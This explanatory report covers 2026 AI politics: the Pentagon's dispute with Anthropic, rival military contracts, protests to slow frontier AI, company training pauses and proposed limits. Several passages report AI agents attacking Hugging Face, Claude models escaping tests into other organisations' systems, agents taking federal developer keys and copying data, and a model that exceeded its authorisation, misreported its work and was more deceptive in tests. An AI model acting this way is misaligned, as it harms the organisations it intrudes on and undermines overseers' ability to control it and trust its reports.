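Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. If the Pentagon wanted neither of the prohibited uses, the two sides disagreed mostly about who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic answered that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned only broad categories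 of use.

A fixed contract term does not give a company a veto over a particular mission, and the Pentagon had accepted these terms for two years. But requiring the military to call the company in real time for an exception would come close to a veto, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to do that.

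The Pentagon's assurance about surveillance is also weaker than it sounds. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and use AI to assemble it into a detailed picture of someone's life. So a contract for "any lawful use" could permit much of what Anthropic wanted to prohibit.

### The government's measures

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. Otherwise he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without limits. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

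Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) describes the two limits as narrow exceptions and says the company had negotiated in good faith.

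Michael set out the Pentagon's formal reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, and that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him "we are very close here".

Anthropic told the court that more than a hundred business customers had asked about the consequences of working with it, and that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Because the company was suing at the time, it had reason to give a high figure. It has done well since, raising $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But a court had blocked the broadest measures by late March, so the company's success doesn't show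 how much they would have cost if they had all stayed in force.

### Two courts, two results

The Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the first designation and the wider bans on 26 March, and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had no real basis for fearing sabotage. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

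In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it did not doubt the company's good intentions. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add others that blocked military tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic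 as supply chain risk*.

Supporters of the Pentagon also make an argument that goes beyond sabotage. Writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks a military cannot plan if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop other defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, as the surviving designation does.

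Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could be used against any contractor (summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

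For now the Pentagon is keeping Claude out of its war work, but other agencies may use it. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, and that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Officials have meanwhile worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a model good at finding security flaws in software. A supplier may keep some bargaining power if it has something its rivals cannot yet match, but this did not save Anthropic's two limits.

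### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's, while Nolan says OpenAI accepted "all lawful use". These accounts can both be true if OpenAI accepted the general clause and added limits. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo, for which he later apologised.

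| Company | Use it accepts | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All lawful uses except two | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | All lawful uses | By its own account, no mass domestic surveillance, directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions |
| Google | Any lawful purpose | Says its models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but has no veto |

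xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google must also remove technical safeguards if they stop the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI's contract seemed stricter to him, but the company had published only part of it. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the principles that OpenAI set out in July. If its contracts really contain those limits, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic. This would support Judge Lin's finding that the government was reacting to Anthropic's public criticism more than to its terms.

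These contracts give little support to the argument that a company should stay in military work to keep its influence. Google stayed and has no veto. Anthropic's contract gave it influence, but the Pentagon excluded the company when it insisted on using that influence. OpenAI is the best example for the argument, but only if its unpublished terms are as strict as it says.

### The QuitGPT boycott

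OpenAI's deal set off a boycott of ChatGPT called QuitGPT. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) reports more than 1.5 million participants, but joining an online campaign doesn't prove that someone stopped using the product. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) provides better evidence from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower.

| Measure for ChatGPT | Change |
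|---|---|
| US uninstalls, 28 February | Up 295 percent in one day |
| Average daily uninstalls, 28 February to 3 March | Up 200 percent on the previous 30 days |
| US downloads, 28 February | Down 13 percent in one day |
| US daily users, 1 March | Down 2 percent on the previous week |
| Worldwide daily users, 2 March | Up 3 percent in one day |

ChatGPT uninstalls rose by such a large percentage partly because few people delete the app on a normal day. The number of people using ChatGPT hardly changed. Claude gained more in relative terms than ChatGPT lost. It reached the top of Apple's US app chart, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. These figures cover only the first few days, so they can't show whether people came back.

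OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. At least one senior employee had resigned and others had objected openly, so the boycott was only part of the pressure. Customers and employees together probably got OpenAI to tighten the deal's terms, but it did not abandon the deal.

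### Whether employees still have leverage

Google's employees tried again in April 2026, when news leaked that the company was about to sign a military deal. Close to 600 signed a letter against it, rising later to about a thousand. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. About one in twenty employees had signed the 2018 letter against Maven, compared with roughly one in two hundred this time, partly because the company had more than doubled in size. Some of those who didn't sign may not have known about the deal, because Google never clearly announced it to them.

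Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune that the company had learned from the 2018 protests. It closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organise. Layoffs have also made employees more cautious, and managers hope that AI will replace some engineers.

A larger change is that refusing military work would now cost Google more. If replacing an engineer costs $1 million, a company that expects to lose $2 billion by defying the Pentagon would have to fear 2,000 resignations before it gave in to its employees. The best AI researchers cost much more to replace, but even at $10 million each, it would take 200 resignations. Google can also point out that its main competitors have accepted the same terms, which was harder to say in 2018.

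Employees still have some power. A few dozen researchers leaving together could delay a new model, and a company in a close race might fear that more than a petition. Employees have also begun to act across companies. Staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor of both, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Others have signed joint statements about the pace of AI development. Such alliances answer the objection that a rival will take the contract, but only if employees at most rivals are willing to act. So far employees have shown that they can embarrass a company and perhaps improve the terms of its military work, but they have not made one give up a major military contract since Maven.

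### Rules for states

Campaigners can also push for legislation, because the "any lawful use" clause ties what the contracts permit to what the law permits. A new law would change all the contracts at once, and no company would lose business by obeying it. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Saying so is easier than refusing a contract, but such a law would also bind its rivals.

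Even under a national law, American forces would still face countries that have no such law. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they decided to start drafting international rules. They have not agreed to make the rules binding, which the United States and Russia oppose.

The Geneva talks normally proceed by consensus, so either country can block a text it dislikes. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the talks have no trade measure to pressure states that stay out, and the states with the most advanced weapons have the least reason to accept one.

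Compliance would be hard to check as well. Measuring stations could detect banned CFCs that drifted in from other countries, but a drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that waits for a human order, and a software update may turn one into the other. Rules on autonomous weapons would also not cover domestic surveillance, the other use that Anthropic refused. They might not cover Maven either, as long as a person approves each strike.

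## The campaign to slow frontier AI development, 2023–2026

The campaign to slow frontier AI asks for much more than the employees who opposed Project Maven did. They wanted Google to give up one small contract, while this campaign wants developers to hold back the product their whole business depends on. By December 2026 no American law limited how fast they could develop it. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all called for a slower pace, OpenAI had twice halted training, and Anthropic had postponed the training of its next model.

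### What each side thinks is at stake

Some campaigners fear that AI will escape human control and kill everyone, and they often quote AI developers on the risk. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a campaign page, cites Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

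Other campaigners care more about the harm AI already does. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports that illustrators at a London march said AI companies copy their work and then replace them. Other marchers worried about data centres' water use. In Florida, students protested against AI surveillance, as WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reports.

Developers earn revenue from each new model and raise money more easily when they are ahead. They also expect strong models to help them build stronger ones, so a company that falls behind may struggle to catch up.

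Many people think faster development does more good than harm. They expect it to speed up medicine and science, and some believe the dangers are manageable. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the misbehaviour of AI agents "an engineering problem". President Trump says the United States must stay ahead of China.

The argument that slowing AI would delay lifesaving medicine depends heavily on how large the danger from AI is. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. If AI might also kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion) to prevent more deaths than it caused. That is less than a hundredth of the risk if Hubinger's 10 percent is right. Someone who puts the risk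 at 0.01 percent couldn't justify the delay even if it removed all of the risk. A slowdown could also increase the risk if more careless developers took the lead.

Amodei wants AI development to slow down but opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely.

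### The protests and their demand

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no developer paused. One signatory, Elon Musk, launched the AI company xAI later that year.

Campaigners then made a smaller request. In September 2025 Michael Trazzi, a former AI researcher, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, and Guido Reichstadter did the same outside Anthropic's in San Francisco. Trazzi's group wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that he would pause if others did. In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause, and he answered "I think so", according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026).

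Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, now demands only that the head of every major AI company publicly promise to pause frontier development if every other major developer in the world credibly does the same. Companies could keep selling their existing models during the pause. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* adds that the companies' researchers would move to narrower applications and safety work.

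Nearly 200 people marched for this demand in San Francisco on 21 March 2026. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. A march in London a few weeks earlier had drawn about 300. On 11 July about 400 people marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported just over 200.

The marchers demand a conditional commitment. The condition makes the demand easier to accept, but acceptance would not by itself slow development. Anthropic's conditional statement in June comes close to what they want.

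Anthropic had made a stronger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its rivals did. According to SFist, the organisers of the March protest complained that Anthropic had quietly dropped this promise in February. The company's argument in June against pausing alone is an obvious reason to drop it. The commitment that replaced it has so far required no sacrifice from Anthropic, though the original might have.

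The largest protest, a national walkout on 20 October, targeted Congress instead of the companies. It called for a freeze on AI development until the public has more say. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had founded the organiser, Irreplaceable, in August. Its 18 listed partners include National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement.

People rallied in about 50 cities and colleges, but only about two dozen came to OpenAI's headquarters, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). No national headcount seems to exist. If the other sites drew similar crowds, the total was about 1,200. Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the nuclear freeze movement, which brought a million people to Central Park in 1982.

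### Opposition to data centres

Far more people oppose data centres than march against AI companies. A Marist poll found that 65 percent of registered voters don't want one in their area, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security company, reported that local opposition blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025.

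Blocking a site doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of computing, because the developer can build somewhere else or try to proceed without the city. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue. Its developers then pursued the project on the same land without having it annexed by the city. Opposition would slow frontier AI more if it raised costs almost everywhere, or if whole states stopped allowing new data centres. Protesters in Colorado asked for such a moratorium in October, as Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reports.

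Most opponents of data centres worry about water, electricity and their surroundings. A company could therefore win many of them over by paying for its own power and using less water, without addressing the risks that worry Trazzi.

### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, which the employees signed in July, asked the American government only to help develop tools for a slowdown, not to use them yet. The signers did not threaten to resign or refuse any work, unlike the Google employees who had done so over Maven.

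Many signatories were leaders whom employees would normally have to persuade. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The statement is therefore weaker evidence of pressure from below than the number of signatories suggests. But after it, any of these companies would find it much harder to call worries about the pace of AI a fringe view.

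Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race" and that nobody is willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

### The incidents and the September essay

In July, agents built on OpenAI's models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI halted development of its models for the first time. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) says that in August OpenAI explained how the agents had worked together, and that reports of other hacks by AI agents came out. Meta also disclosed an incident that month. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems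 without permission.

On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting a model to do what people want. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

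In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps: companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China. Only the first could happen without other parties, and Anthropic committed to it at once.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk agreed within days that development should slow. Altman said pacing did not mean stopping, and he expected progress to remain rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be", according to the Los Angeles Times. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. The company put off going public that year while it worked on safety.

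Trump called the efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", as AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) reports. A group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session until it passed AI safeguards. Johnson replied that rushing to regulate would lose the race to China, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*.

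On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, and in another they copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Within hours, the company paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company will resume only when it is confident in additional safeguards, and that it expects to pause again in future.

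Three days later OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or describe its work accurately, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests.

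### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord calls for companies to monitor what their models can do, including whether the models hack other systems, and for an internal team and then an outside auditor to check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent board members receives the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new legal requirements.

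An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but the accord leaves the companies to decide which results are bad enough to stop training. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor in Sydney, objected that it lets them "define what counts as safety". The accord also sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. On the day of the signing, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

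### Pachocki's proposed limits

On 22 November Pachocki proposed a limit that applies to development itself. Companies would agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He suggested measuring that level partly by *perplexity*, which captures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its logarithm is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

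where N is the number of pieces in a test text and each p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Better predictions make L smaller. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) reports the values Pachocki published. If they use natural logarithms, as in the formula, they translate into the typical probability that a model gives to the right answer.

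| Level | L | Typical probability of the right next piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 37 percent |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40 percent |
| Powerful cybersecurity and mathematics abilities appear | below 0.80 | above 45 percent |
| Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51 percent |

Small improvements in prediction go with large changes in what a model can do, so a limit would have to be quite precise. The companies would first have to agree on a common test, because each currently tests on different texts and a model scores better on text that resembles its training data.

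A company could also get around the limit by improving how its models reason. Reasoning step by step lets a model solve harder problems without lowering its perplexity, so the model could become much more capable and still comply. Pachocki acknowledges this problem, which is presumably why he also wants other measurements.

Pachocki did not propose a number or a starting date. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman endorsed the idea. No other company had publicly signed up when Pachocki made the proposal. Still, it was more concrete than the September essays because it named something that outsiders might be able to measure. Pachocki also published figures that give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, which puts the company at a small disadvantage.

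### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei announced two voluntary steps in his second essay, on 30 November. One was that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic did this mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and not a response to any security incident (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

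Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. But the company probably lost less than six weeks of progress, because its researchers could keep working on better methods in the meantime and its computers could do other jobs.

The second step is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. It may use the model for safety and security research immediately. The waiting period addresses a gap in most earlier promises, which let a company keep a dangerous model from the public but still use it internally to build the next one.

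The amount of work a company loses by waiting to use a new model depends on how much the model speeds up research. If it makes researchers 10 percent faster than the old one, the company loses 1.4 days of work by going 14 days without it. The law Amodei wants would make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days, so each would lose 6 to 9 days of work. If a new model made research ten times as fast, however, even the 14-day wait would lose the equivalent of 126 days of work with the old model. The rule delays research only slightly today, but the delay would be much larger in the runaway situation it is meant for, which is also when a company would be most tempted to abandon it.

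OpenAI published its own statement the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They asked other developers to commit to the same, but set no threshold or timetable.

### Words, voluntary acts and binding rules

| Kind | Examples from 2026 | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Amodei's calls for a slower pace, the agreement of Altman and Musk, the White House accord, Pachocki's proposed limits | Each speaker or signatory |
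| Voluntary acts | OpenAI's two training halts and cancelled release; Anthropic's embedded evaluators, six-week delay and 14-day rule | The company |
| Binding rules | State laws on subjects such as risk disclosure and incident reporting | The state's legislature, or Congress by overriding it |

None of these binding rules limits the pace of development. Trump's order of 2 June suggests that companies voluntarily give the federal government new models for a 30-day review before release, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The Democrats, who will control Congress in 2027, may try to pass a milder bill, but Trump opposes broad restrictions and can veto it.

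The companies kept releasing models throughout. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but in November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was already ranking its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Altman and Amodei had both said that progress would continue, so these releases are consistent with the calls for a slowdown, but they make it unlikely that customers noticed one.

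Anthropic had already held back Mythos from February to June, which was longer than the six-week delay and came before most of the public pressure of the autumn. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost a good part of a several-month lead by waiting.

### What moved the companies

The protests can't explain much of the timing of the companies' main steps, which came in clusters after other events. OpenAI and Anthropic had not directly answered Stop the AI Race by its July march. The hunger strike may have prompted the question that Hassabis answered, but his reply was short. If the protests had a larger effect, it was probably on politicians.

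Pressure from employees fits the September statements better. Coxon resigned four days before Amodei's essay, and Altman and Musk joined in shortly afterwards. But Amodei and Pachocki had signed the July statement, and Pachocki had published his warning before Coxon left. The resignation may have affected when the chief executives spoke and how much attention they got, but it is much less likely to have changed their minds.

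Amodei thinks recruitment is a strong influence. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The account is flattering to Anthropic but plausible, because the few hundred best researchers are extremely valuable to every developer.

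Incidents best explain OpenAI's halts. The company stopped training after the Hugging Face attack and again within hours of disclosing the federal cases. It cancelled GPT-6.1 after the model failed its tests. Commercial interest could have led to the same decision, since few businesses would pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

The effect of expected regulation is harder to judge. In September the president and the Speaker opposed quick action, so the companies had little to fear from Congress in the short term. That changed when the Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. Pachocki's proposal and Amodei's second essay followed within four weeks. But Anthropic had disclosed its training delay to investors on 26 October, so the election result cannot have caused the delay, though Anthropic may have expected that result.

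Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the delay. Anyone who stole its weights could copy a product that cost billions to develop, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. But its prospectus warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. The delay probably served both safety and business, which would explain why Anthropic chose it over a general pause.

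Better evidence would separate these causes, though much of it lies inside the companies.

| Main cause | Evidence one would expect |
|---|---|
| Protest | Internal discussion of the protests, and more restraint at companies that campaigners target than at similar ones they ignore |
| Employees | Restraint after waves of resignations or rejected job offers, even in months without incidents |
| Incidents | Pauses that start after an incident and end when the company has fixed the fault |
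| Expected regulation | Voluntary steps that resemble pending bills, and that companies drop if the bills fail |
| Commercial interest | Delays mainly where they protect sales or cost little, and fewer of them when a rival pulls ahead |

The last two rows suggest a test for 2027. If Congress fails to act and a competitor overtakes Anthropic, the company will have little regulatory or commercial reason to keep delaying. If it still delays, that would be good evidence that its concern about safety is sincere.

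### Whether anyone can check the delay

The blog Tech Trenches argues that outsiders cannot know whether Anthropic's delay was real. Nobody outside the company saw the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. Outsiders cannot verify the 14-day rule either, because Anthropic itself draws the line between capability research and safety research and has not said that anyone will check which jobs used the new model.

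The author reasonably believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining for more than a month, and later presented the delay to the public as an act of safety leadership. But a company can set an early date and then postpone it, and investors could not easily prove that the original date was unrealistic.

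Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic's warnings keep coming close to product launches and fundraising. A company that launches several products a year and is preparing to go public will often be doing one or the other, so the timing is weak evidence of planning, which the author admits he cannot prove.

Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and wants a law requiring testing and embedded evaluators. Anthropic has already let some outsiders in, including the evaluation group METR, which worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. An evaluator could confirm the dates of a training run much more easily than it could measure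 the speed of research, and publishing those dates would give away little.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry, or its largest companies, shapes the rules to suit itself. Critics suspect that the leading developers want rules that newcomers can't afford. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful companies in one country set the limits for everyone. Tech Trenches adds that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily pay for government tests and embedded evaluators, while a challenger has to pay for them with far less money.

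Smaller developers already complain about the voluntary federal reviews. The largest companies met officials at the White House in August to discuss the framework, but the government kept it private. In September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Keeping the framework private will make it harder for small companies to prepare for the rules than for those that helped discuss them, even if nobody intended that.

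Amodei's law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. It would spare most small companies and might even help them catch up while the leaders wait. A challenger would bear the law's full burden only when it reached the frontier, so the law would protect the leaders more from their closest rivals than from start-ups. It would slow the leaders too, which a company interested only in its competitive position would not want.

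Anthropic's private requests are better evidence of its position than its essays. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that the company was promoting in Congress leaked in October. The bill would have let the government ask a court to stop a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said this would weaken a California law that Anthropic had supported in 2025.

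Two days after the first report, Anthropic said it would change the wording on state laws. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that following it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points, but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low and that its attempt to lead by example also speeds up the race. The change suggests that public criticism can shift at least a company's stated lobbying position.

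A rule can favour the largest companies and still reduce harm. The CFC ban worked although DuPont expected to profit from it, because governments set dates and quantities that DuPont could not change alone. For AI, the comparable details would be the threshold at which a developer must stop and who decides when it may continue. Amodei proposes that a government agency decide both, but his essay names no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit.

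## Whether rivals would follow if a leading AI developer slowed down

A leading AI developer that slows down alone gradually loses its lead. Once a rival catches up, the leader's restraint delays the most dangerous models only if the rival slows down too.

### How large the leads are

Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He can see Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders can't. But he gave these figures to show that a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to keep them low.

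The research group Epoch AI scores models on an index of general capability. From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looks only at models that anyone can download. He measures how far behind a model is from the first day a publicly available closed model reached its score on a common index. On 3 December the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published it a month earlier. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better downloadable model, so its size depends a good deal on the date of measurement.

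Both methods date models from their public release, although a company may have been using a model internally for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. The gap also varies by subject. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best downloadable model 6 to 7 months behind in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025.

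America's advantage in computing capacity is larger than its lead in models. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing capacity for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing in the past, that should put American models about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks Chinese companies close about half of that gap through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

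Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing that the last one took. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so by this estimate each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. If American companies gave up half their capacity, the ratio would fall to 8 and the lead would shrink from 13 months to about 10. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar argument from an older estimate, in which a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years. These conversions are rough, but they suggest that a moderate limit on computing would shorten the American lead by less than one might expect.

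### How long a lead would last

Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Suppose the wait is 75 days and shortens the developer's lead by 75 days each time. A rival would then catch up after a number of generations equal to the lead in days divided by 75.

| What rivals do during each wait | One company waits, 3-month lead | All American companies wait, 6-month lead over China | The same, 12-month lead |
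|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their pace | 1.2 generations | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Work at half their pace | 2.4 | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| Work a quarter faster | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

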